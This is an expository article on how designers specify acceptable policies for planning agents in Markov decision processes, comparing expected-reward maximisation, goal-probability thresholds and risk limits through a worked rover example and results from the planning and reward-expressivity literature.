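# Specifying acceptable behaviour for a planning agent: expected value, goal probability and avoidance of disaster

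## Markov decision processes, policies and acceptance rules

A planning agent is a machine or program that works out in advance what to do in the situations it may meet. When the results of its actions depend partly on chance, a plan may not be able to guarantee its outcome, so whoever builds the agent must decide which plans are good enough to run. An acceptance rule is a condition for deciding this, either by ranking the plans or by sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Three rules are common: the agent should maximise its expected total reward, it must reach a goal with at least a stated probability, or it must almost never enter a disastrous state. If every failure is a disaster, setting a minimum probability of success is the same as setting a maximum probability of disaster, but the two requirements differ when the agent can fail harmlessly.

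### The model

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the situations the agent can be in, called states, the actions open to it in each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, write p(s′ | s, a) for the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and add a probability distribution over starting states. Most versions also assign each step a number, called the reward.

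"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. As Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) explain in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, knowing the path to the current state must not change these probabilities. A model that records only a vehicle's position violates this condition if worn wheels make the vehicle more likely to get stuck. Adding wheel wear to the state fixes this but increases the number of states.

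Running the agent produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The history is the part of the trajectory that has happened so far.

### Goals, disasters and dead ends

Many planning problems have goal states, which the agent should reach, and disastrous states, which it should avoid. Omidi and colleagues assume that both sets are absorbing, meaning that an agent that enters one never leaves it. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) makes the same assumption about its unsafe states, which represent irreversible failures such as a robot's collision. If both sets are absorbing, no trajectory can include both a goal state and a disastrous one.

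Some trajectories reach neither a goal nor a disaster. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which even the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0. This includes disastrous states with no way out, but also states in which the agent has merely run out of options. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) studies planning on a limited budget and calls an agent that has overspent "lost". Such an agent can do nothing more, but nothing terrible need have happened. Geibel and Wysotzki make the distinction that matters for safety by separating error states from other terminal states, which include both goals and harmless endings.

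The transition probabilities do not distinguish a harmless dead end from a disastrous one. The agent can never reach the goal from either. The person who writes the specification makes the distinction by labelling some states as disastrous, so a rule based only on whether the agent reaches the goal cannot take it into account.

### A rover with three routes

Take a rover that has to reach a site and can go by the Road, the Ridge or the Shortcut. The figures are invented.

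| Route | Reaches the goal | Ends up stranded | Meets disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ridge | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Shortcut | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 |

As an MDP, the example has four states (start, goal, stranded and disaster) and a single decision, taken at the start. The other three states are absorbing, so "stranded" is a dead end. It is harmless because the rover, though it has failed its mission, is intact and endangers nobody.

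In an extended version, the stranded rover can either call for help, which ends the mission harmlessly, or try to free itself, which leads to the goal with probability 0.90 and to disaster with probability 0.10. "Stranded" is then no longer a dead end, because some policy can reach the goal from there. A rover that takes the Road and tries to free itself whenever it is stranded reaches the goal with probability 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.98 and meets disaster with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02.

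| Route, and action if stranded | Goal | Harmless end | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, call for help | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Road, free itself | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Ridge, call for help | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Ridge, free itself | 0.981 | 0 | 0.019 |
| Shortcut | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 |

### Policies

Each row of these tables describes a policy, a rule for choosing the agent's action at each point. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) lists strategy, scheduler and adversary as names used in other fields. In the most general class of policies, the agent may choose its next action at random, with probabilities that may depend on its whole history. A deterministic policy never chooses at random. The rover's basic problem has three deterministic policies, one per route. A rover that flips a fair coin between Road and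 Ridge follows a randomised policy, and its figures are the averages of the two rows: goal 0.85, stranded 0.145, disaster 0.005.

Policies also differ in how much of the past they use. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it chooses each action with the same probability every time the agent visits that state. "Try the radio twice, then give up" is deterministic but not stationary if the failed attempts leave the rover's state unchanged.

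Whether a policy is stationary depends on how the modeller defines the states. Suppose the coin-flipping rover, once stranded, frees itself if it came by the Road and calls for help if it came by the Ridge. This policy depends on history if the model has a single "stranded" state, but the same behaviour is stationary if that state is split in two, one for each route. Omidi and colleagues make a similar remark about earlier work by Ávila and Junca, whose policies are stationary only if the state includes a yes-or-no marker for past visits to the states to be avoided.

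A policy and a starting distribution together determine the probability of every event that a trajectory may or may not satisfy, as Tkachev and colleagues set out in detail. A row of three numbers can therefore represent a policy, at least for an acceptance rule that depends only on how trajectories end.

### Probabilities as expected values

Two of the three forms of rule concern probabilities, while the other concerns an expected total. The gap between them is smaller than it looks. Let I be a variable that equals 1 if some event happens and 0 if it does not. Its expected value is

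E[I] = 1 × P(event) + 0 × (1 − P(event)) = P(event).

The probability of an event is the expectation of its indicator, a variable that is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Tkachev and colleagues accordingly treat probability as a special case of expected utility. Steinmetz and colleagues compute goal probabilities this way, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. For the Road, the expected total of that reward is 0.80.

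When the total builds up step by step, the 1 for a disaster must be added exactly once. If 1 were added for every step the agent spent in a disastrous state, the total would measure how long it stayed there. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid this with an extra absorbing state. The agent's move there from the error state adds 1 to the total, and nothing is added afterwards. They then prove that the expected total equals the risk, which they define as the probability of ever entering an error state.

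Their proof needs an undiscounted total. Planners often multiply a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1, so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 incurred ten steps ahead adds only about 0.35. A discounted total therefore never exceeds the true risk and usually understates it, which can make a policy look safer than it is. Omidi and colleagues reach the same identity by averaging the indicator over ever longer stretches of time. Because the sets are absorbing, the average tends to 1 on trajectories that enter the set and to 0 on all others.

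### Ranking and testing

With E for expectation and r_t for the reward at step t, the three forms are:

- maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ = 1 gives the plain total;
- P(the agent ever reaches the goal) ≥ p, where p is the goal threshold;
- P(the agent ever enters a disastrous state) ≤ δ, where δ is the risk limit.

Notation varies between papers and is sometimes misleading. Omidi and colleagues use δ for the probability of staying safe, so their δ = 0.99 corresponds to a risk limit of 0.01.

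All three quantities are expectations, but the first form uses its expectation differently from the other two. Maximising an expected total ranks all policies and selects the best, while a threshold or a limit accepts or rejects each policy independently of the others. The same quantity can be used either way. For example, Steinmetz and colleagues use the name MaxProb for the task of finding the policy with the highest goal probability, and AtLeastProb for finding any policy that reaches a given threshold, or proving that none exists.

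A ranking can put a very poor policy first if the alternatives are worse, so the top policy may not be good enough. Any policy that passes a test is good enough, but there may be no such policy. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that the set of feasible policies, those that meet the requirement, can be empty if the limit is strict enough. A test also does not rank the policies that pass. In effect, it specifies a set of acceptable policies, which *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats as one formal notion of a task. However, applying a test can take less computation. A planner that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the achievable goal probability can stop as soon as the lower bound reaches the required probability p or the upper bound drops below it, without finding the best policy.

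A designer can use a test to rule out some policies and a ranking to choose among the rest. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) defines its problem this way, as maximising expected payoff among the policies whose risk stays within a threshold.

### What each test leaves open

A goal threshold does limit disaster, though only loosely. If goal and disaster exclude each other, the probabilities of goal, disaster and neither add up to 1, so

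P(disaster) = 1 − P(goal) − P(neither) ≤ 1 − p.

A goal-probability threshold of p limits the risk of disaster only to 1 − p, because every failure could be a disaster. A threshold of 0.95 therefore allows disaster in one run out of twenty. To guarantee a risk of at most 0.001 through the threshold alone, a designer would need p = 0.999, which would exclude any policy that fails harmlessly more than once in a thousand runs, even if it never leads to disaster. The bound also depends on goal states being absorbing. If a rover can reach its site and then roll into a ravine, the probability of reaching the goal and the probability of disaster can both be 1.

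The field's terminology has sometimes obscured the difference between reaching a goal and avoiding an error. Geibel and Wysotzki discuss planning work by Fulkerson, Littman and Keim in which "safety" means the probability of reaching a goal state. They note that this probability equals one minus the risk when goal and error states are the only possible endings, but may be smaller when a process can also end in a state that is neither.

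A larger gap is that a risk limit sets no minimum probability of success. A rover that never leaves a safe base has probability 0 of reaching the goal and probability 0 of disaster, so it satisfies every risk limit, including δ = 0. The same problem arises in program verification. Mutual exclusion, a standard requirement, forbids two processes from being in their critical sections (code that only one process may run at a time) together. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, observes that an algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section satisfies this requirement trivially. Verifiers therefore pair such "safety" properties, which forbid something bad, with "liveness" properties, which require that something good eventually happen.

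Learning agents do reach the idle solution. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen, with a cost of 1 for dropping it and a limit on the expected total cost. A dropped pen cannot be recovered, so the total never exceeds 1 and, discounting aside, the limit is a risk limit in the sense above. Tightening the limit made failures rarer and the policy more timid. At 0.01, the hand learned nothing about the task and did not move. In a second experiment, on a grid-world island with a penalty for entering the water, the agent shuttled between two or three squares near the start and failed to reach the goal consistently. It had no action for staying put, so shuttling was about as close as it could get to standing still.

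Both agents were also rewarded for doing the task, so neither experiment isolates the effect of a risk limit. Mani and colleagues attributed the timidity to early failures that led the agents to overestimate danger everywhere. The island agent did learn to reach the goal once they gave it each square's distance from the water, so the fault there lay in the learning. The logical point about risk limits doesn't depend on experiments, but the results suggest that a learner can easily get stuck doing nothing even when it is rewarded for moving.

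An agent can satisfy a risk limit by doing nothing only where waiting is safe. Geibel and Wysotzki test a six-by-six grid in which error states line two of the edges and every move goes astray with probability 0.21. Their minimum-risk policy ignores reward but still heads for one of the two goal states, because reaching a goal ends the exposure to error. A tight risk limit would push an agent towards the goal in such a world, but not where the agent has a safe place to wait.

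## Maximising an expected objective and what one reward function can express

A planner that maximises an expected total needs a number for every outcome, including disaster. In the rover example, a designer could award 1 for reaching the goal, subtract a penalty L for a disaster and give 0 for being stranded. A route's expected total is then P(goal) − L × P(disaster), and the choice of L determines how much risk the rover takes.

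### The Bellman equation

A planner could compute this total for every policy and keep the best, but a problem with n states and k actions in each has kⁿ deterministic stationary policies. Dynamic programming, the standard alternative, stores one number per state: V(s), the largest expected total that the agent can still collect from s onwards. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)],

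where r(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a, and V is 0 in the absorbing states. The best action in s is the one with the greatest expected sum of immediate reward and value of the next state. Value iteration solves the equation by guessing every V(s), recomputing each from the right-hand side, and repeating until the numbers settle.

The extended rover problem is small enough to solve by working backwards. With L = 5, a stranded rover gets 0 if it calls for help and an expected 0.90 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.40 if it tries to free itself, so V(stranded) = 0.40. At the start, the expected values are 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.88 for the Road, 0.90 − 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.40 = 0.886 for the Ridge and 0.97 − 0.15 = 0.82 for the Shortcut. The best policy takes the Ridge and tries to free the rover if it is stranded.

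The equation doesn't depend on how the agent reached s, so the agent needs no memory. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates the standard result that in finite MDPs with discounting, there is a single deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. This generally doesn't hold for acceptance rules that combine a ranking with a limit.

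### Pricing a disaster

In the basic version of the example, where "stranded" is final, the expected totals are as follows.

| Penalty L | Road | Ridge | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The Shortcut is best for L below 3.5, the Ridge for L from 3.5 to 10, and the Road for L above 10. Each threshold is the number of extra successes per extra disaster from taking the riskier of two routes. Taking the Shortcut instead of the Ridge adds 0.07 to the probability of success and 0.02 to the probability of disaster, or 3.5 extra successes per extra disaster. Taking the Ridge instead of the Road gives 10. The rover accepts extra risk whenever it brings more than L extra successes per extra disaster.

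The optimal route changes abruptly at these values of L. Raising L from 4 to 9 changes nothing, while raising it from 9.9 to 10.1 cuts the probability of success from 0.90 to 0.80 and the risk from 0.01 to 0. No penalty makes a plan with a risk of 0.02 the only optimal one. At exactly L = 3.5, a coin toss between Ridge and Shortcut has that risk and is optimal, but so is either route by itself. In the extended version, the rover stops trying to free itself at L = 9 and switches from the Ridge to the Road at L = 10, and the Shortcut is never optimal. A designer who tunes L by watching the rover's behaviour may therefore see no change over a wide range of values, then a large change after a small adjustment.

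It is better to set L by considering what risk of disaster the designer would accept. As Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, the absolute size of a reward has no meaning, because multiplying all utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves every preference unchanged. Once the goal is worth 1 and being stranded 0, only L is left to choose. Suppose the designer can swap a stranded rover for a gamble that ends in disaster with probability q and at the goal otherwise. The gamble is worth (1 − q) − qL, which equals 0, the value of being stranded, when q = 1/(1 + L). A designer who would accept a disaster risk of up to one in eleven would therefore set L to 10, and one who would accept at most one in a thousand would set it to 999.

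A large enough penalty enforces any risk limit above zero, provided the agent has a safe alternative. If the rover can stay where it is and score 0, its best policy scores at least 0, so P(goal) ≥ L × P(disaster). The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so P(disaster) ≤ 1/(1 + L). But enforcing the limit this way makes the agent overly cautious. To guarantee a risk of at most 0.01, the designer needs L = 99. At that penalty the rover takes the Road, although the Ridge would also have met the limit and succeeded more often.

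### A finite price for dead ends

Much planning research minimises cost instead of maximising reward. In a stochastic shortest-path problem, every action has a cost, and the agent should reach the goal at the lowest expected total cost. This works only if some policy is certain to reach the goal. Otherwise, under any policy, the agent may get stuck in a dead end and accumulate cost forever, so every policy has infinite expected cost.

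Kolobov and colleagues consider assigning a finite penalty D to a dead end, after which the process stops. In their example, a traveller remembers on the day of a concert in another city that he has a ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get him there, while a cheap airline might miss the connection. Since failure costs him no more than the price of the ticket, he should take the airline.

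Simply adding D has an odd consequence. Take a state with one action, which costs ε(D + 1) and leads to the goal with probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost from that state is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

The agent can still reach the goal from this state, yet the state's expected cost is higher than D, the cost of a dead end. With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, it is 100.1. Kolobov and colleagues add that a larger penalty cannot resolve the paradox, but this is true only because the cost of the action in their example grows with D. If the action's cost is fixed at 10.1, the state has a lower expected cost than a dead end for any D above 101. However, no single D removes the paradox from every problem.

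Their repair is to let the agent give up. In any state whose expected cost reaches D, it pays D and stops. With J(s) for the lowest expected cost from s and C(s, a) for the cost of an action, the Bellman equation becomes

J(s) = min{ D, min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) J(s′)] }.

This is equivalent to giving every state an extra action that has cost D and leads straight to the goal. The goal can then be reached with certainty from every state, so ordinary shortest-path algorithms apply. Kolobov and colleagues call the resulting class fSSPUDE, for shortest-path problems with unavoidable dead ends and a finite penalty.

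Giving up makes sense for a concert, but a rover halfway along a crumbling ledge may not have that option. D also penalises every kind of failure equally. If the rover incurs D whether it ends up stranded or destroyed, and travel carries no penalty, the expected penalty is 0.20D for the Road, 0.10D for the Ridge and 0.03D for the Shortcut. The Shortcut has the lowest expected penalty for every positive D, and raising D only widens its lead over the safer routes. A designer worried about disaster has to give it a separate penalty.

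The dead-end penalty D is an indirect way even of making the agent reach its goal. Kolobov and colleagues describe an agent with two options. One reaches the goal for certain at a cost of 3, and the other has a cost of 1 but is equally likely to lead to the goal or a dead end. With D = 4, both options have an expected cost of 3, so an agent that minimises expected cost is indifferent between them. They prove that every problem has some threshold for D above which the policies with the lowest expected cost are also the ones most likely to reach the goal, but they know of no principled way to find it. In their experiments on two families of benchmark problems, a guess of D = 500 was always high enough.

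Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that for any fixed penalty D, there is a problem in which D favours a policy less likely to reach the goal. They also compare a policy that has a goal probability of 0.90 and an expected cost of 1,000 with one that has a goal probability of 0.89 and an expected cost of 1. If the agent incurs those costs whether or not it reaches the goal, D must exceed 99,900 for the first policy to be preferred.

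### An infinite price

If L is infinite, because no gain could make up for some disasters, the expected total is minus infinity for any policy with a positive probability of disaster, however small. The rover still takes the Road if it is open and perfectly safe. If the Road is closed, the Ridge and the Shortcut have the same expected total, although one is three times as risky as the other. If the Road is open but has a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, all three routes have the same expected total. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of an expedition to Everest. Every plan carries some risk of death, so an infinite penalty cannot help the climbers choose between plans.

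Their remedy is to compare policies first by the probability of reaching the goal and then, when those probabilities are equal, by the expected cost of the trajectories that reach it. Shakerinava and colleagues derive a similar order for safety from assumptions about preferences. They start with an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. This violates the continuity axiom, which requires a break-even gamble like the one that fixed L above. Without continuity, representing the preferences takes two numbers instead of one. The agent first compares the probability of avoiding the terrible outcome, and uses expected utility only to break ties.

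Such a lexicographic order ranks the Ridge above the Shortcut when the Road is closed. But it would give up any amount of success for the slightest reduction in risk. If the Road's risk were 0.009999 and the Ridge's 0.01, the agent would take the Road even if that route almost never reached the site. In the corresponding case of goal and cost, Freire and Delgado prove that an arbitrarily small gain in goal probability can justify an arbitrarily large cost. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that their order suits only objectives that cannot be traded against each other, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

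### Giving the goal its own utility

Freire and Delgado look for something between a penalty, whose effect depends on the scale of costs in each problem, and a strict order, which ignores cost almost entirely. Their GUBS criterion (Goals with Utility-Based Semantic) scores a trajectory with total cost C as

U = u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not.

Here u is a utility function that falls as cost rises but stays between two bounds, and K is a fixed bonus for success. The agent maximises the expectation of U. If K exceeds the gap between the bounds, every successful trajectory has a higher U than every unsuccessful one, because a success scores at least the lower bound plus K and a failure scores at most the upper bound. Among successful trajectories, U is higher when the cost is lower.

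That is an order on trajectories. Policies succeed or fail with various probabilities, and when comparing policies GUBS does allow a trade-off between goal probability and cost, within a limit set by K. If the gap between the bounds is 1, an agent can prefer a policy with goal probability P′ to one with a higher goal probability P only if P′/P > K/(1 + K). With K = 1, the preferred policy must be more than half as likely to succeed as the other. With K above 89, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 beats one that succeeds with probability 0.89, whatever their costs. K does not have to grow with the costs, as the penalty D did.

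Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a river five squares wide. A traveller starts near a waterfall and can either walk to a distant bridge or swim across, in which case the current sweeps him one square downstream at each step with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The bridge takes 201 steps but is certain to work, so a strict order always chooses it. With K = 1, GUBS gave a goal probability above 0.96 in all three currents and chose the bridge only in the strongest. In that current, GUBS achieved a lower goal probability for a given expected cost than a plain penalty did. This is unsurprising because GUBS optimises a curved function of cost rather than expected cost itself, and the gap shrank when they used a flatter curve.

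The curve also means that the agent has to keep track of its accumulated cost. The experiments used u(C) = e^(−0.1C), for which the first unit of cost lowers utility by about 0.095 and the fifty-first by about 0.0006. A traveller who has already walked a long way should therefore accept much more additional cost for the same increase in the chance of success than one who has just set out, even if both are on the same square. The optimal policy is stationary only if the state includes the accumulated cost, which makes the problem larger. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, a later paper on GUBS, counts this dependence on the past as a drawback.

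GUBS gives no bonus for failure, whether harmless or disastrous. A designer could subtract L from the same score for a disaster, but would then have to decide again what L should be.

### The reward hypothesis

All of these schemes are attempts to express what the designer wants as the expectation of one number. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* and later papers show that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal and which rewards are allowed. The usual restriction is to Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest state and action.

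*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Markov reward can represent preferences between gambles over histories exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Completeness means that, for any two gambles, either one is preferred or they are equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Continuity means that if A is preferred to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C. The fifth axiom is specific to sequences. Under it, adding the same step before two histories can change the preference between them only by scaling its strength by a fixed factor, the discount.

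Maximising under a risk limit breaks independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for constrained problems in general. In the rover example, suppose that the designer allows a risk of at most 0.01, prefers every policy within the limit to every policy outside it, and ranks the policies within it by goal probability. The designer then prefers the Road to the Shortcut, whose risk of 0.03 exceeds the limit. Now suppose that the rover must take the Road with probability 0.7, and that the designer chooses the route only for the remaining 0.3. If the designer chooses the Shortcut, the overall risk is 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009, which is within the limit, and the goal probability is 0.851, compared with 0.80 for the Road. The designer now prefers the Shortcut, although the only change was to add the same 0.7 chance of taking the Road to both options.

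Someone who accepts expected utility theory will see a defect here, because what the rover should do in one branch now depends on what it would have done in a branch that did not occur. Someone who is responsible for the mission's total risk may see nothing wrong, because that total depends on both branches. The axioms show what the designer gives up by combining a limit with a ranking, but not whether it is worth giving up.

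### Sets of acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues consider a designer who specifies a set of acceptable policies, all deterministic and stationary, and looks for a Markov reward that gives them higher value than all other policies. In the equal version, every acceptable policy must be optimal and every other policy worse. In the range version, acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each beats every unacceptable one.

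The central counterexample has two states and two actions. The states could be two sites that a rover alternates between regardless of its actions, and the actions could be using sensor A or sensor B. The task is to use a different sensor at each site, in either arrangement. Policy AB uses sensor A at the first site and B at the second, and the other policies are named the same way. AB and BA are acceptable, while AA and BB are not. If AB and BA are both optimal, then both sensors must be optimal at each site, so AA and BB are optimal too.

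The range version fails here as well. A policy's expected total is the sum, over states and actions, of its expected visits (the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, discounted if the reward is) multiplied by the reward for each visit. The rover's choice of sensor does not change how often it visits each site, and therefore

V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB).

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The reward for using a sensor at one site cannot depend on which sensor the rover uses at the other, but the task is defined entirely by that dependence.

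The two versions give different results if only BB is unacceptable. The equal version fails because making AB, BA and AA all optimal again makes BB optimal. The designer can satisfy the range version by rewarding sensor A more than sensor B at both sites, which ranks BB last.

The problem disappears if the state also records which sensor the rover used last, because a reward for switching sensors at every step then captures the task. Bowling and colleagues point to follow-up work by Abel's group that resolves the example by constructing such states. The impossibility result applies to rewards in a given model and doesn't cover what a designer could achieve by changing the model.

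Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the less often a suitable reward function existed.

A designer can find out which case applies. For the equal version, the test of Abel and colleagues computes the expected visits of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then sets up a linear program, an optimisation with linear constraints, whose unknowns are the rewards. The acceptable policies must have equal totals and must exceed the others' totals by a margin, which the program maximises. If the largest margin is positive, the program has found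 a suitable reward; otherwise none exists. The running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input includes the list of acceptable policies, which may be enormous. The method also requires that rewards can be any real number. When the designer may use only a finite set of values, a variant of the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

In a small grid world with a goal, a fire and a 0.35 chance of slipping sideways, Abel and colleagues compared a reward designed in this way with the usual one of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The acceptable set contained two very cautious policies, under which the agent never moves in a direction that could take it into the fire and relies on slips to make progress. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, soon found one of them under the designed reward. Under the usual reward, it settled on policies that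 were close to the acceptable ones but not identical. The fire penalty, equal in size to the goal reward, was too small to make that much caution optimal.

### When one reward can replace several

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) starts from the observation that designers often find it more natural to write down several objectives than to merge them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single Markov reward can replace several. They consider any rule that ranks all policies by their expected totals on k reward functions, and require the single reward to produce the same ranking in the same environment. They prove that if any single reward does this, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too, so only a rule equivalent to fixed weights can be reduced to one reward.

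One of their corollaries covers the rule most relevant to a designer with a safety requirement, which is to maximise one total reward once another reaches a threshold. Policies that miss the threshold rank below those that meet it and are ordered by how close they come. A single reward function can reproduce this ranking only in degenerate cases, such as when the threshold is so low that every policy meets it, or when the two rewards already rank all policies alike.

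With a risk limit of 0.01, the rule ranks the rover's routes in the order Ridge, Road, Shortcut, and a penalty between about 5.7 and 10 produces the same order. But Skalse and Abate consider all policies, including randomised ones. A policy that takes the Shortcut once in a hundred trips and the Ridge otherwise has a risk of 0.0102, just over the limit, so the rule ranks it below the Road. An expected total changes smoothly as the share of Shortcut trips changes, so under any penalty that puts the Ridge above the Road, a mixture with a small enough share of Shortcut trips also ranks above the Road. A weighted sum therefore cannot reproduce the rule's abrupt change in ranking at the risk limit.

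How much this matters depends on how much of the ranking the designer needs. Skalse and Abate note that if a task consists of one deterministic stationary policy, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They also want the reward to rank suboptimal policies correctly, because planners and learning algorithms seldom find the optimum in a complex environment. The agent's behaviour then depends on how the reward orders the policies it can find, most of which are suboptimal. The possible demands apply to the rover with a limit of 0.01 as follows.

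| What the reward must get right | Penalties that achieve it |
|---|---|
| The best route (Ridge) | 3.5 < L < 10 |
| Both acceptable routes above the Shortcut | L > 5.67 |
| The order of all three routes | 5.67 < L < 10 |
| The order of all policies, randomised ones included | none |

With L = 4, an agent that optimises perfectly would be safe, but a learner that has not yet discovered the Ridge would not be, because the Shortcut (0.85) beats the Road (0.80). A designer may not need the full ranking, though. A mixture that exceeds the limit by 0.0002 probably doesn't have to rank below every policy within the limit, unless the limit is exact.

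A related result of Skalse and Abate explains why GUBS needs memory. They prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can replace each trajectory's total with a curved function of that total across all possible trajectories, as a designer might want in order to make an agent risk-averse. Any rewrite of the reward that keeps the trajectories in the same order only rescales or shifts the total. In the rover's basic problem, however, the designer can assign any utilities, because everything depends on a single final outcome.

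### Adding dimensions

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, uses several rewards instead of one. A policy is acceptable if its expected total on each reward reaches a lower bound, and it does not have to maximise anything. Two rewards are enough for the two-sensor task. Sensor A earns 0 on both, while sensor B earns +1 on the first and −1 on the second. The lower bounds are 2 and −8, so the rover must use sensor B between 2 and 8 times, with later uses counting for less under a discount of 0.9. On the shuttle route, the discounted count is 0 for AA, 10 for BB, about 4.7 for AB and about 5.3 for BA, so only AB and BA, the acceptable policies, meet both bounds.

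Miura proves that this always works for deterministic policies, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical expected visits, for example because they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Each policy's expected visits define a point, and each reward with its bound excludes every point on one side of a flat surface. A set of these bounded rewards can separate the acceptable policies from the others if no unacceptable point is a weighted average of acceptable ones. Deterministic policies are at the corners of the space, and a corner is never an average of other points. A single reward with a single bound needs a stricter condition, that no weighted average of acceptable points equals a weighted average of unacceptable ones. The two-sensor task does not meet this condition, because a coin toss between AB and BA gives the same expected visits as a coin toss between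 AA and BB.

The theorem guarantees that suitable rewards exist, but the designer may need as many as there are unacceptable policies, and Miura gives no algorithm for finding them. A risk limit is much simpler and needs only one reward, −1 for disaster, with a lower bound of −δ. One reward is also enough to rank policies by a weighted sum. The impossibility arises when the designer tests policies on one quantity and ranks those that pass on another. Abel and Ho accordingly list constrained goals among those more expressive than Markov reward, and note that dynamic programming can still handle them.

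### The case for a single total

Expected utility has advantages that these results do not affect. It ranks every policy, including the unacceptable ones. If the Road is closed and the risk limit is 0.005, no route passes the test, and the test alone gives no way to choose between the remaining routes. With a penalty of 5, expected utility still ranks the Ridge (0.85) above the Shortcut (0.82). Shakerinava and colleagues count among the approach's main advantages that it compares suboptimal policies reliably and that a designer can write down utilities without knowing how the environment works.

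It also makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose that a rover with a risk limit of 0.01 works in two regions and must commit to one route in each. The first region has the same three routes as before. In the second, the Ridge has a goal probability of 0.95 and a risk of 0.011, while the other routes are unchanged. Under the limit, the rover takes the Ridge in the first region and the Road in the second. No single penalty L produces both choices, because the first requires L below 10 and the second requires L above about 13.6. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that a task can be expressible by some reward in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

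The limit also gives poor results. In the first region it allows extra disasters in exchange for 10 successes each, but in the second it rules out a better trade, 13.6 successes per extra disaster, because the risk is a tenth of a percentage point above the limit. A designer who believes that disasters and successes have a constant exchange rate should not want such a rule. The limit also implies an exchange rate, but that rate changes from one region to the next and nobody has to state it.

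It may be hard to state how bad a disaster is relative to a success. Abel and colleagues quote a remark by Littman and co-authors about the difficulty of putting a meaningful dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork, and it is harder still to put one on the loss of a life. If a designer can say only that a disaster is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a success is good, that range is too wide to decide between the Ridge and the Road. If a regulator or an insurer requires the risk of disaster to be at or below 0.01, that limit is enough to select the Ridge, and the designer doesn't have to say how bad a disaster is.

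## Requiring that the goal be reached with a stated probability

With a goal threshold p, as with a risk limit, the designer does not have to state how bad a failure is. Several policies may meet the threshold, so the planner also needs a way to choose among them.

### Three planning tasks

Let P*(s) be the highest probability with which any policy can reach the goal from state s. Steinmetz and colleagues study three tasks. MaxProb is to find a policy that achieves P* from the starting state. AtLeastProb is to find a policy that reaches the goal with probability at least p, or to prove that no such policy exists. ApproxProb is to find a policy whose goal probability is within a chosen margin of the maximum.

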